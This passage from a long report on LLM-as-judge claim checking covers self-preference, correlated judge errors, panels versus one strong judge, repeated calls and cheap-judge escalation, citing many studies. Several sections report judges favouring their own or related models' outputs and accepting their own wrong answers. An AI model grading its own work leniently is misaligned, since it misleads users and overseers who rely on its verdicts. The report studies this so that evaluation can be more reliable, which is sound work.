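| 1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 11% |
| 1 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 5% |
| 1 | GPT-4o | 32% | 17% |
| 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51% | 17% |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 32% | 27% |

Each of these judges passed between a third and somewhat more than half of the answers that contained an unsupported claim. Judging by the rates, the first test had only 62 such answers and the second had 68, so each miss rate is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way. Even with that uncertainty, none of the judges came close to catching every unsupported answer.

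The two tests used different answers, and the second set was probably harder. On the second set, GPT-4o with the old prompt missed about 71% of the unsupported answers, and GPT-5 with the same prompt missed 72%. The revised prompt reduced GPT-5's misses to 32% but raised its false alarms from 7% to 27%. These results suggest that the prompt's wording affected the verdicts far more than the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5 did.

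Neither paper reports how many unsupported answers the whole panel would pass, because the leaderboard never combines the verdicts on a single answer. It averages scores over hundreds of answers, which suits a ranking. On the public prompts, GPT-4o scored each model 9 to 21 points lower than Gemini 1.5 Pro did. This matters little to the ranking when the same three judges grade every model. But a user checking one conversation would get many more flags from GPT-4o than from Gemini.

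Jacovi and colleagues found that the judges rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than those of other models, and they call a panel essential when the judges are among the models being ranked. The published scores allow a rough check that accounts for differences in judge strictness and model quality. All three judges graded each of the three judge models, giving three scores of a model by itself and six by another model. The self-scores average 83.2% and the others 81.1% on the public prompts, and 82.6% and 80.7% on the private prompts. Self-preference of about 2 points could reorder two closely matched models on a leaderboard, but it is much smaller than the difference in strictness between the judges.

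Version 2 has no judge from Anthropic or xAI, so if judges favour models from their own families, those two developers are now at a disadvantage. The top four models for grounding are all from Google and OpenAI. But the fourth is 7 points ahead of the best Claude model, which is more than a bias of a few points in each judge would explain.

### How much judges favour their own output

Most studies of self-preference have judges rank answers or pick the better of two. Claim checking requires a yes-or-no verdict, and the closest measurement is in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* by Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026). They gave twelve judges criteria that a program can check, such as an instruction to use no commas, so the right verdict was known. They then divided the share of failures each judge missed in its own outputs by the share it missed in outputs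 from unrelated model families. With a ratio of 1.5, a judge that misses 20% of unrelated models' failures misses 30% of its own.

On instructions of this kind, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but none exceeded 1.5 and only two clearly differed from 1. On computer code, where the judge had to decide whether a program would pass a test, the ratios ran from 0.83 to 20. GPT-5 had the ratio of 20 but was also the most accurate of the twelve, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so a high ratio does not necessarily mean many misses. Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when a judge compared two outputs directly. In medical conversations, they found less self-preference on criteria about accuracy than on criteria about communication. Both results suggest that checking claims against a text is among the tasks less affected by self-preference.

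The bias is clearest when models rank answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places above the average rank the other seven gave it, out of a possible seven places. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Revealing the writers' names made the gap slightly smaller, so the judges were probably responding to style or content rather than to a label.

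The results were less uniform when the same judges gave scores. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than outside judges did, yet scored them 0.75 points lower on a scale of 0 to 5, probably because it scores everything harshly. In simulated consultations of two to eight turns, the ranking effect was about half as large, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, and did not clearly change with length. Ansari and colleagues have not completed the review by physicians, so the study shows that judges disagree about their own answers but not which judgments are right.

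The preference extends to relatives. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four open-weight families (models whose weights anyone can download) choose between pairs of answers, 9,312 times in all. No judge rated its own text. The difficulty is that a judge from a strong family will often prefer its relatives simply because they wrote the better answer. Awuni and colleagues write the support that judge family j gives to candidate family c as

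P(j, c) = 0.5 + b(c) + g(j, c)

where b(c) is the general strength of the candidate family and g(j, c) is the extra support peculiar to that pairing. Comparing a judge's support for its own family f with its support for the other three gives 4/3 × [b(f) + g(f, f)], which mixes quality with favouritism. Comparing the support that family f gets from its own judge with the support it gets from the other three judges gives 4/3 × g(f, f), and the quality term drops out.

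The measured self-preference depends heavily on which comparison is used. In the first, Qwen, the strongest family, appears to favour itself by 16 points and Yi, the weakest, not at all. In the second, both appear to favour themselves by 7.6 points. The average over the four families is 6.7 points. Judges seem to favour familiar text, since text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it per word piece, and controlling for this statistically removed 61% of the effect. Other mixes of judges changed 18.5% of the outcomes compared with a panel that weighted the families equally.

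*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) raises another measurement problem. A judge that can't answer a question itself is likely to misjudge any wrong answer to it, including its own. The paper corrects for this by comparing the judge's votes for itself with its votes for another model in the same position. After this correction, self-preference remained statistically significant in only 51% of the examples from earlier findings, though those examples accounted for 89.6% of the total measured self-preference.

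### Why a model passes its own errors

A judge model can accept its own wrong answers even if it doesn't favor its own writing. If it misread the evidence while answering, it may misread it again while checking. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verification Mirage*, using six small open-weight models and questions about medical images. In a fresh session, the models accepted an average of 71.0% of their own wrong answers.

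Some of this is general leniency. To separate it out, Jin and colleagues had each of the six models judge the wrong answers of all six, with the writer's identity hidden, and adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each writer's errors were. All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. At those ratios, a judge that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

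When one of the models answered a question again without seeing its first, wrong answer, the new answer matched or agreed with the original error 79.0% of the time. Asking the same model to "check again" is therefore weak protection, even if the program hides the earlier answer. Jin and colleagues got better results with a narrower question. They had the model work out which visible detail would separate its answer from a rival one, look for that detail with both answers hidden, and then decide. This cut the acceptance of wrong answers by 14.6 points compared with the best method that answered afresh. For a specification, the equivalent would be to ask "Do retries count towards the limit?" and compare the reply with the claim. The figures won't carry over directly, because misreading a scan is a different failure from misreading a sentence, and larger models may repeat themselves less.

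On problem-solving tasks, judges do better when they come from a different family than the model they are checking. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, ran 37 models on nine benchmarks, from Sudoku and school mathematics to general knowledge. They compared models checking their own solutions, solutions from other models in their family, and solutions from other families. They measured verifier gain, which is the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share of all solutions that are correct. If a model solves 60% of problems and 75% of the solutions a judge accepts are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points.

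Gains from checking were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from a different model family. Models that were better at solving problems were generally more accurate judges, but they were also more likely to accept a wrong solution from themselves or a model in the same family. Lu and colleagues plausibly suggest that the strongest models gain little from checking themselves because they already do so while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

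Lu and colleagues also found that a judge accepted more wrong answers when its own solutions were more similar to those of the model it was judging, both within and between families. Similarity of solutions is therefore a better guide for choosing a judge than the developer's name. They counted Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, although both come from the same developer, so part of the cross-family advantage came from pairs that a user would think of as related. The tasks also had no source documents. The gains were larger for logic and mathematics than for factual recall, and comparing a claim with a passage is not much like either.

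### One same-model review and one outside review

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether a second reviewer should come from another developer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean (ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts), and Song had five errors planted in each, 150 in all. Reviewers then listed the errors they found. In the main comparison, they worked in a fresh session and saw only the text. A program matched their findings to the planted errors by location and keywords.

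Two reviews by Claude together found 64 of the 150 errors, or 42.7%. One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85, or 56.7%. Both models found 35 of these errors, and each found many that the other missed.

GPT-5.4 may simply be the better reviewer, so this result is weaker support for mixing developers than it appears. Its single review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. Comparing the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews helps separate the effect of mixing from GPT-5.4's ability. On the 29 texts where all the reviews succeeded, the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82. The difference is 4.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 10.3, so the mixed pair may have no advantage. A clearer test would also have GPT-5.4 write some of the texts and Claude review them. If mixing still helped, GPT-5.4's ability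 as a reviewer could not fully explain the benefit.

Other details weaken the headline figure. Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the headline pair uses the best run. Mixed pairs from other runs found as little as 44.7%. The matching program may also have undercounted Claude's findings in the first run, because it compared keywords with Korean text and 20 of the 30 Claude reviews were in English. Finally, the errors were planted, so the test measures which errors a reviewer notices, but not whether a model repeats its own misreading. That risk is the main reason for using an outside judge.

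Song did find that the results varied with the kind of text. On the tutorials, which are the closest to a user's manuals, all six arrangements with an outside reviewer had a higher F1 (30% to 42%) than all four with Claude (17% to 25%). On code, Claude scored higher than every outside reviewer. The weakest outside reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 24.0% overall, compared with 28.6% for a fresh Claude session, so a different developer's model is of little use as a reviewer if it is much weaker.

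### Would one outside judge be enough?

Most of this evidence supports not letting the model that wrote an answer judge it. One judge from a different model family serves that purpose as well as three, and better than a panel that includes a model from the same family as the answering model, because that judge brings back some of the bias.

Suppose an outside judge misses 30% of unsupported claims and a judge from the writer's model family misses 45%, in line with the highest ratios that Pombal and colleagues found on simple instructions. If errors were independent and the majority decided, a panel of two outside judges and one from the writer's family would miss 28%, barely better than one outside judge, at about three times the cost. Three outside judges would miss 22%. Both panels would miss more in practice, since judges often err on the same claims. A user who knows which model wrote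 the answers should therefore leave its whole family off the panel.

Users don't always know which model wrote an answer. Some products switch between models without telling the user, and a long conversation may contain answers from several. A panel is a reasonable precaution in these cases, because no single model family can decide the result. A panel also helps because, as Pombal and colleagues point out, most models are probably related to some extent, through similar training data or through training on one another's outputs. With three judges, it is less likely that all of them are closely related to the model that wrote the answer.

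When Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote among judges from five model families, self-preference fell but didn't disappear, and accuracy stayed level or rose. Including good judges contributed more to the improvement than mixing families did. Cheng and colleagues, who developed the best-known panel for document checking, also tested a panel on another of their benchmarks, which compares short factual answers with a reference answer. The panel, made up of models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, produced the same rankings as Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, so they kept the single judge because it was simpler. However, that task is easier than reading a contract, and judges that produce the same rankings can still disagree on individual answers.

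If no judge comes from the same family as the model that wrote the answer, one judge avoids self-preference as well as three do. The remaining argument for a panel is that its members catch different errors, and the panel helps less the more often they miss the same ones.

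## The case for one strong judge

Supporters of a single judge argue that current models mostly miss the same errors. If so, a second and third judge repeat much of what the first found, and when they are weaker, they can outvote it on claims it judged correctly. A user would then do better to use only the most accurate judge from outside the answering model's family.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

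The hope that several judges will beat one rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group that votes between two options, one of them correct. Condorcet assumed that every voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and that voters err independently, so one voter's mistake makes another's no more or less likely. Under these assumptions, the majority of an odd-numbered group becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%. If each judge is right on 70% of claims, the majority of three independent judges is right on 78%, and the majority of nine is right on 90%.

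Judges on real panels differ in accuracy, and their errors are not independent. The difference in accuracy alone can make a panel worse than its best judge. Suppose three judges err independently, and one is right on 90% of claims while the other two are right on 70%. A majority vote is right on only 87%, because the two weaker judges overrule the stronger one wrongly on 8% of claims and correctly on only 5%.

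Independence also fails, even though no judge sees another's verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that voters who never communicate can still err together because they share causes of error, such as misleading evidence. The judges on a panel read the same claim and passages, usually under the same instructions, and were trained on much of the same text. If the search finds a specification's general rate limit but misses an exception thirty pages later, every judge will probably pass a claim that the exception refutes.

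Adding judges can make the verdict worse on claims that most judges get wrong. Suppose four-fifths of claims are straightforward and each judge is right on 80% of them, while the rest are misleading and each judge is right on only 30%, so each judge is right on 70% of claims overall. If the judges' errors are independent within each group, a majority vote of nine judges will be right on 98% of the straightforward claims but only 10% of the misleading ones. The vote will then be right on 80% of all claims, compared with 90% if errors were fully independent, and even a very large panel would be right on only about 80%.

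### How many votes a panel is worth

The effective number of votes expresses this loss as a single figure. To compute it, take a set of items with known answers and write down for each judge a 1 where it was wrong and a 0 where it was right. The correlation between two judges' lists, φ, is 1 if they err on exactly the same items and 0 if their errors are unrelated. For k judges with an average correlation of φ,

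effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The formula comes from survey statistics. If each vote has variance v, the average of k correlated votes has variance v(1 + (k − 1)φ) ÷ k, and the average of n independent votes has variance v ÷ n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the formula.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an average correlation (φ) of 0.391 among nine judges. The table shows the effect of this correlation, and of a lower one for comparison, on panels of different sizes.

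| Judges | Effective votes at φ = 0.391 | Effective votes at φ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.68 | 2.14 |
| 5 | 1.95 | 2.78 |
| 9 | 2.18 | 3.46 |
| No limit | 2.56 | 5 |

At the measured correlation, going from five judges to nine adds less than a quarter of a vote. Choosing less correlated judges can help as much as adding more. The least correlated trio of Kohli's nine judges was worth 1.95 votes, about the same as an average panel of five.

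The effective number of votes doesn't measure how good the votes are, since nine poor judges and nine good ones get the same figure if their errors are equally correlated. In the earlier example, three outside judges each miss 30% of unsupported claims. If they erred independently, their majority would miss 22%. With a correlation of 0.391 between their misses, it would miss about 28% under the beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated votes. A single judge that missed 25% would do better than this correlated majority.

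### Nine judges from seven families

Kohli used nine judges, two each from OpenAI and Meta and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. The judges labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets in ChaosNLI, where 100 people labelled every item. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. These options closely match "supported", "contradicted" and "not addressed". In AlphaNLI, the judge chooses between two hypotheses. The label that most people chose counts as correct.

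| Dataset | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Nine independent judges, simulated | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |

The simulated judges had the same individual error patterns as the real ones, but erred independently among items of similar difficulty. The real panel scored 8 to 22 points lower than the simulated one. The real panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by two items in a thousand, and Kohli had to break eleven ties arbitrarily on that dataset.

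Agreement among all nine judges was also weaker evidence than it seems. On MNLI, they were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of them. If the judges had been equally accurate but independent, about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong, instead of 9.1%. Unanimity was still informative, because the majority was right on only 63.1% of the items where any judge disagreed. But a user who sees three "supported" verdicts beside a liability clause still has reason to read the clause.

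Using judges from different developers did little to reduce the correlation. On MNLI, pairs from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The three most correlated pairs were all from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93, lower than the average for groups of seven chosen from the nine judges. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels left the panel's effective number of votes almost unchanged. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

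Weighting the votes recovered little of the shortfall. Weights based on each judge's measured accuracy raised the panel's score on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2%. The best result from a stable method was on AlphaNLI, where it closed 10.5% of the gap between the real and the simulated panel. Another method, which used the correlations, closed 20.6% of the gap on a fourth dataset but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI. Using the best judge alone would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI and 33% on AlphaNLI.

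These items probably exaggerate the correlation we would see on claims about a contract, because people often disagree about the right label. Kohli drew equal numbers of items with low, medium and high disagreement among people, and at least 80 of the 100 people agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items. When people disagree about an answer, nine judges may all give a defensible reading that differs from the majority's, which the calculation counts as nine shared errors. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, and on 22 of these no label had the support of half the people.

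Ambiguity can't explain most of the correlation, though. On the 179 clearer items, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.30. In the fourth dataset, RewardBench, judges choose the better of two answers, and the labels don't depend on a vote among annotators. There the nine judges were equivalent to 1.99 independent votes, and the best judge scored 95.5% to the panel's 92.7%. The correlation hasn't been tested on long documents, where judges might overlook different clauses.

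### The same wrong answers

A much larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), supports the same conclusion. It compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and questions that usually had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

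More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different developers and had different designs. A panel of the best available judges may therefore make many of the same mistakes. The developer's name was also an unreliable guide to which models were alike. One model from Google and one from Writer, a smaller company, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

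This evidence is indirect for claim checking. The verdict is either supported or unsupported, so two judges that are both wrong always agree. A panel's value depends on how often its judges are wrong on the same claim, which the 60% figure doesn't measure. The figure does suggest that models go wrong for similar reasons, and judges with similar weaknesses are likely to fail on the same claims.

Unequal accuracy could explain why some panels lose to their best member, and a panel of nearly equal judges helps test that explanation. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had 16 small open models decide whether answers to mathematics, science and general questions matched a reference answer, then tested every trio from the five most accurate judges. The best trio was right on 89.61% of nearly 65,000 items and the best single judge on 89.55%, a difference that chance could easily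 explain. If their errors had been independent, three judges this accurate would have been right on about 97%. Because the judges were close in accuracy, overlapping errors must account for nearly all of that gap.

### One judge against three on supplied documents

The most direct comparison on supplied documents comes from FaithJudge, Tamber and colleagues' method for checking summaries and answers. Before judging a summary, the model reads other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the unsupported passages. Tamber and colleagues tested this on FaithBench, which has ten summaries of each of 75 articles. They showed the judge nine annotated summaries of an article and asked it to judge the tenth.

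| Judge | Balanced accuracy on FaithBench |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 77.5% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% |
| Majority of these three | 80.7% |
| o3-mini-high | 84.0% |
| Majority of all four, ties count as unsupported | 80.2% |

The panel of three beat each of its members, so voting helped. But it scored 3.3 points below o3-mini-high, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Adding that model to the panel, where the three weaker judges could outvote it, did not close the gap.

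In a second comparison, Tamber and colleagues replaced the weaker judges with Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, which were closer to o3-mini-high in accuracy. This test covered summaries, answers to questions, and descriptions of businesses written from structured data.

| Task | Majority of three | o3-mini-high |
|---|---|---|
| Business descriptions | 85.8% | 85.1% |
| Answers to questions | 83.8% | 85.4% |
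| Summaries (RAGTruth) | 88.0% | 84.9% |
| Summaries (FaithBench) | 79.1% | 77.6% |

The panel had higher balanced accuracy than the best single judge on three of the four sets, and its average across all four was 0.9 points higher. Its macro-F1 was higher on only two. Tamber and colleagues kept the single judge to save money. Even a small gain might justify two more judges for a user with an important contract, but the panel lost on the set of answers to questions, which is closest to the user's conversation.

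The two comparisons suggest that voting can help when the judges are about equally good and is likely to hurt when one is clearly better. They don't show how well either design would work on a new document. FaithJudge needs human annotations of other answers about the same text, which a user with a single contract rarely has. Without such examples, o3-mini-high scored at most 68.8% on FaithBench, so the examples made far more difference than any choice between one judge and three.

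### Asking one judge several times

A language model can give different verdicts on the same claim when asked twice, because it chooses its words partly at random. A user with one strong judge can therefore ask it several times and combine the answers. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested this on about 1,750 questions with four candidate answers each. The judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 and succeeded only if it scored the correct answer higher than the other three. With one call per answer, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 71.7% of the questions. Averaging the scores from eight calls per answer raised this to 81.5%, and about 70% of the gain came from the first three calls.

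Much of this gain probably came from breaking ties, which counted as failures. Ties fell from 20.4% of questions with one call to 4.5% with eight. Breaking ties at random would also have turned some of them into successes. A single supported-or-unsupported verdict can't tie in this way, so repeated calls are likely to improve claim checking less.

Calling the same judge repeatedly also can't correct a consistent misreading. Lail and Markham describe the benefit of repetition as "noise control, not new judgment". A majority vote moves each verdict towards the one the judge usually gives, whether or not that verdict is right. If a judge passes a particular unsupported claim on 30% of calls, a majority of three calls will pass it 22% of the time. If the judge passes it on 70% of calls, that figure rises to 78%.

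Cost is a better argument for repeated calls. Eight calls to GPT-5.4 cost five times as much as one, because the provider charged once for reading the question and answer and then for eight outputs. With a long contract, reading makes up most of the cost, so several short verdicts from one judge might cost little more than one. With three judges from different developers, each developer would charge for reading the whole contract. But the examples in this test averaged only 576 tokens, and Lail and Markham switched off the models' extended reasoning. Leaving it on may itself reduce noise.

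The most expensive judge was not the best either. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, succeeded on 84.8% of the questions with eight calls, at 1.3 times the cost of a single round with GPT-5.4. Price is a poor guide to accuracy, so choosing one strong judge takes some testing.

### Which judge is the strong one?

All these comparisons identify the best judge using the correct answers, which a user with a new specification doesn't have. The best judge on one set of texts may be mediocre on another. In Kohli's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score on SNLI, 6.5 points above the panel. On MNLI, a very similar task, it scored 68.3%, 3.7 points below the panel.

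The best judge also varies by dataset when judges check summaries against documents. With one of the prompts that Tamber and colleagues tried without annotated examples, o3-mini-high had the highest balanced accuracy on two of four datasets, GPT-4o on the third, and Qwen-2.5 72B on the fourth, where o3-mini-high trailed it by 7.8 points.

For a user who can't tell which judge is best, it is fairer to compare a panel with an average judge. Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, and their majority vote scored 4.5 points higher than a judge picked at random would on average. Few people choose that blindly, since published benchmarks and small trials give some guidance, but a panel can protect against a poor choice even when it doesn't beat its best member.

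The ranking of judges is sometimes more stable. In *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinations, nine small judges from different developers each received the context, the question and the answer. Qwen3.5-9B was the best of the nine on every dataset. When one model is this consistent, results on public data are a reasonable basis for choosing it.

Some defenders of panels cite how often strong judges disagree. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to check answers one assertion at a time. Two of these judges disagreed on about 11% to 22% of assertions, depending on the pair, leaving the third to decide. The paper concludes that the three are not redundant. But a disagreement rate can't show that the majority is right more often than the best judge, because adding an inaccurate judge to an accurate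 one would also produce many disagreements.

A panel can also provide a measure of doubt, which a single verdict doesn't. Li (2026) argues in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* that weak judges are worth keeping if the user wants a probability and has labelled examples for learning how far to trust each judge. A judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, provided the user knows to reverse its verdicts. Even an unreliable judge's disagreement can be a sign that an item is difficult.

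Li tested this on four collections of items that asked judges to pick the better of two answers. After calibration on half of the items, the full panels gave better probabilities than the five most accurate judges on all four collections. The difference was largest on RewardBench 2, where the average log loss was 0.006 for the full panel of 174 judges and 0.013 for the top five. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 99.4% and 98.7% for the correct answer. Without calibration, dropping the weak judges could improve accuracy. A user with three judges and no labelled claims can't calibrate them, and would do better to leave out a judge known to be weak than to give it an equal vote.

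## The case for a cheap judge that passes hard claims to a stronger one

Many claims about a document are easy to check. If a specification contains the line "100 requests per minute per key" and the model repeats it word for word, almost any judge will accept the claim, so there is no benefit in paying for a frontier model to check it. Sending claims to the frontier model only when the cheap judge is not confident avoids that fee on the rest.

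Li, Miao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared a cheap judge with sixteen others on 4,850 public test items in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026). Thirteen of the other judges, all language models, were unanimously right on 68% of the items, and the cheap judge was right on 99.8% of those. On the remaining items, escalation works only if the cheap judge has low confidence when it is wrong and the stronger judge gets those items right.

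### Decision models

The cheap judge in these studies is a decision model. TypeSafe, a software company, introduced the category with Jev in September 2026, and by late October a public index of such models had 228 entries. A request to Jev contains the claim, the passages, a question and the permitted answers. The reply contains no text, only a probability for each answer, such as 3% for "supported" and 97% for "unsupported".

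TypeSafe charges $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output. An ordinary language model writes its verdict token by token, often after reasoning that the provider also bills for. GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model from OpenAI, costs about $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, as inferred from do Rosario and Atef's published costs.

A decision model gives no reason for its verdict. The report can show the retrieved passage, but the reader has to work out why the judge flagged the claim. Its probabilities also shift with the form of the question. Jev can choose between labels, answer yes or no, or pick a level on a scale. When Li and colleagues asked the same 48 questions in each form, the label and yes/no probabilities differed by 5.5 percentage points on average. Rewording the instructions changed 4 of 48 verdicts, so a threshold is valid only for the exact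 question used to set it.

### Confidence and the threshold

A decision model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the answer it chose. With a 90% threshold, the pipeline accepts every verdict at or above that confidence and escalates the others. If Jev gives the programmer's claim "retries are free" a 3% chance of being supported, its confidence in "unsupported" is 97%, and the pipeline keeps that verdict. If Jev gives "the limit is 100 per minute" a 62% chance, its confidence is 62%, so the pipeline uses the strong judge's verdict, which is made without access to Jev's answer.

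A judge's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the judge is right, so that 90% of the verdicts with 90% confidence are correct. Users can estimate the error rate from calibrated confidence, but escalation depends more on ranking, which means giving wrong verdicts lower confidence than right ones. Calibration can improve without improving the ranking. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a standard correction to rescale a small Llama model's confidence on trivia questions. The average calibration error fell from 4.6 to 1.3 percentage points, but the order of the answers stayed the same, so the scores were no better for picking out the wrong ones.

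On document claims, Jev's probabilities can be inaccurate, and its confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones only moderately well. Among 495 claims, do Rosario and Atef found a group that Jev gave about a 5% chance of being supported, yet 29% of the claims in that group were supported. A randomly chosen right verdict had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

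Li and colleagues describe a way to set the threshold with about 100 labelled items from the user's own material:

1. Run both judges on the labelled items.
2. For each candidate threshold, work out the pipeline's final verdict on every item. Score the item +1 if the pipeline is right and the strong judge alone is wrong, −1 if it is the other way round, and 0 otherwise.
3. Take the mean d and standard deviation s of the n scores, and compute the lower bound d − 1.645s ÷ √n.
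4. Choose the lowest threshold with a bound of −0.02 or higher, which limits the likely loss to two points of accuracy. If no threshold qualifies, escalate everything.

With 100 items, two losses and no gains give a mean of −0.02 and a lower bound of −0.043, so that threshold fails. A threshold with even one loss fails unless the pipeline gains at least two items elsewhere. Simulations by Li and colleagues support this strictness. Over many trials, a rule based only on the mean chose a threshold that lost more than two points 40% to 50% of the time. Using the lower bound reduced this to about 5%, and to 0.6% when each kind of material had its own threshold.

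For claim checking, the procedure should be changed to use a labelled set with many more unsupported claims than a typical conversation contains, and the user should measure the loss of accuracy on those claims separately. If 5% of claims are unsupported, 100 labelled claims will include only about five unsupported ones, and the threshold will depend almost entirely on the supported claims. A two-point loss of accuracy could then mean missing 20 more of the 50 unsupported claims in every 1,000.

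### What escalation saves on document claims

Do Rosario and Atef ran both Jev and Astra on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact, then used the stored verdicts to calculate what an escalation pipeline would have done. They have a commercial interest in cheap checking, because Do Rosario founded and leads CustomGPT.ai, whose product includes claim verification, and Atef works there. However, they have published their predictions and code, and several of their findings count against escalation.

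| Arrangement | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims missed | Cost per 1,000 claims | Cost for 200,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.27% | 23.2% | $0.048 | about $10 |
| Jev, with 29.9% escalated to Astra | 74.10% | 19.2% | $2.92 | $584 |
| Astra alone | 73.83% | 14.1% | $8.93 | $1,786 |
| Astra alone, more reasoning allowed | 74.11% | 13.1% | $10.70 | $2,140 |

The accuracies are too close to rank. The 95% interval for the difference between Jev and Astra runs from 5.6 points in Astra's favour to 4.5 in Jev's, and a second run of Jev changed its score by 0.8 points. The test was also a poor measure of Astra's full ability, because the prompt forbade reasoning in the reply and, in the cheaper setting, OpenAI reported no hidden reasoning on 407 of the 495 calls.

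Escalation cut Astra's bill by two thirds, but the pipeline passed 5.08 percentage points more of the unsupported claims than Astra alone. The 95% interval is 1.5 to 9.1 points, though the difference is not quite significant after correcting for the number of tests. If 5% of the 200,000 claims were unsupported, the pipeline would save $1,202 and pass about 508 more unsupported claims. That is a saving of $2.37 per extra miss, which few people checking a contract would accept.

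However, part of Astra's lower miss rate comes from flagging more claims overall, whether or not they are supported. The published counts imply that Astra wrongly flagged 26.6% of supported claims and Jev 18.2%. In a set of 1,000 claims, 50 of them unsupported, Astra would produce about 7 misses and 253 false alarms, and Jev about 12 misses and 173 false alarms. At these rates, Astra is the better judge only if one miss does at least 18 times as much harm as one false alarm.

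Jev's confidence may have contributed little to the result. Escalating about the same share of claims at random gave 73.4% at $2.81 per thousand. In do Rosario and Atef's tests, choosing claims by confidence beat random choice at all six shares they tried, by 0.65 to 2.5 points, but on 495 claims differences of this size could be luck. Li and colleagues tested nearly ten times as many items, most of them answers checked against evidence. Escalating by confidence gave them 90.2% accuracy, compared with 89.0% for random escalation at the same cost.

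The figure of 29.9% also averages over two very different thresholds. Do Rosario and Atef chose the threshold 1,000 times on different parts of their data. They chose one that escalates 17% of all claims in 669 cases, and one that escalates 65% in 253 cases. With 65% escalated, the pipeline cost $6.43 per thousand claims and missed 27 of the 198 unsupported claims, compared with 28 for Astra alone. This threshold is the more sensible one for a contract, but it saves only 28% of the cost, and the miss count comes from the same claims used to compare the thresholds.

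These savings matter more when volume is high or the text is long. Checking 100 such claims from a single conversation with Astra alone would cost 89 cents. If a wrong verdict wastes $5 of somebody's time, escalating a claim is worth the fee if the strong judge is at least 0.2 percentage points more likely to be right. But these requests averaged only about 840 tokens. If the judge rereads a 32,000-token contract for every claim, 100 claims would cost about $32 with Astra and 13 cents with Jev, before any discount for repeated text. Escalation therefore makes most sense for companies that check thousands of conversations and for users who check claims against very long documents.

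### Verdicts to read off and verdicts to work out

Li and colleagues found that Jev's accuracy was within about two points of Astra's when a judge could read the verdict directly from the text. Jev fell behind when the judge had to derive or verify a result, by 7 points on expert knowledge, 13 on code, 14 on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles.

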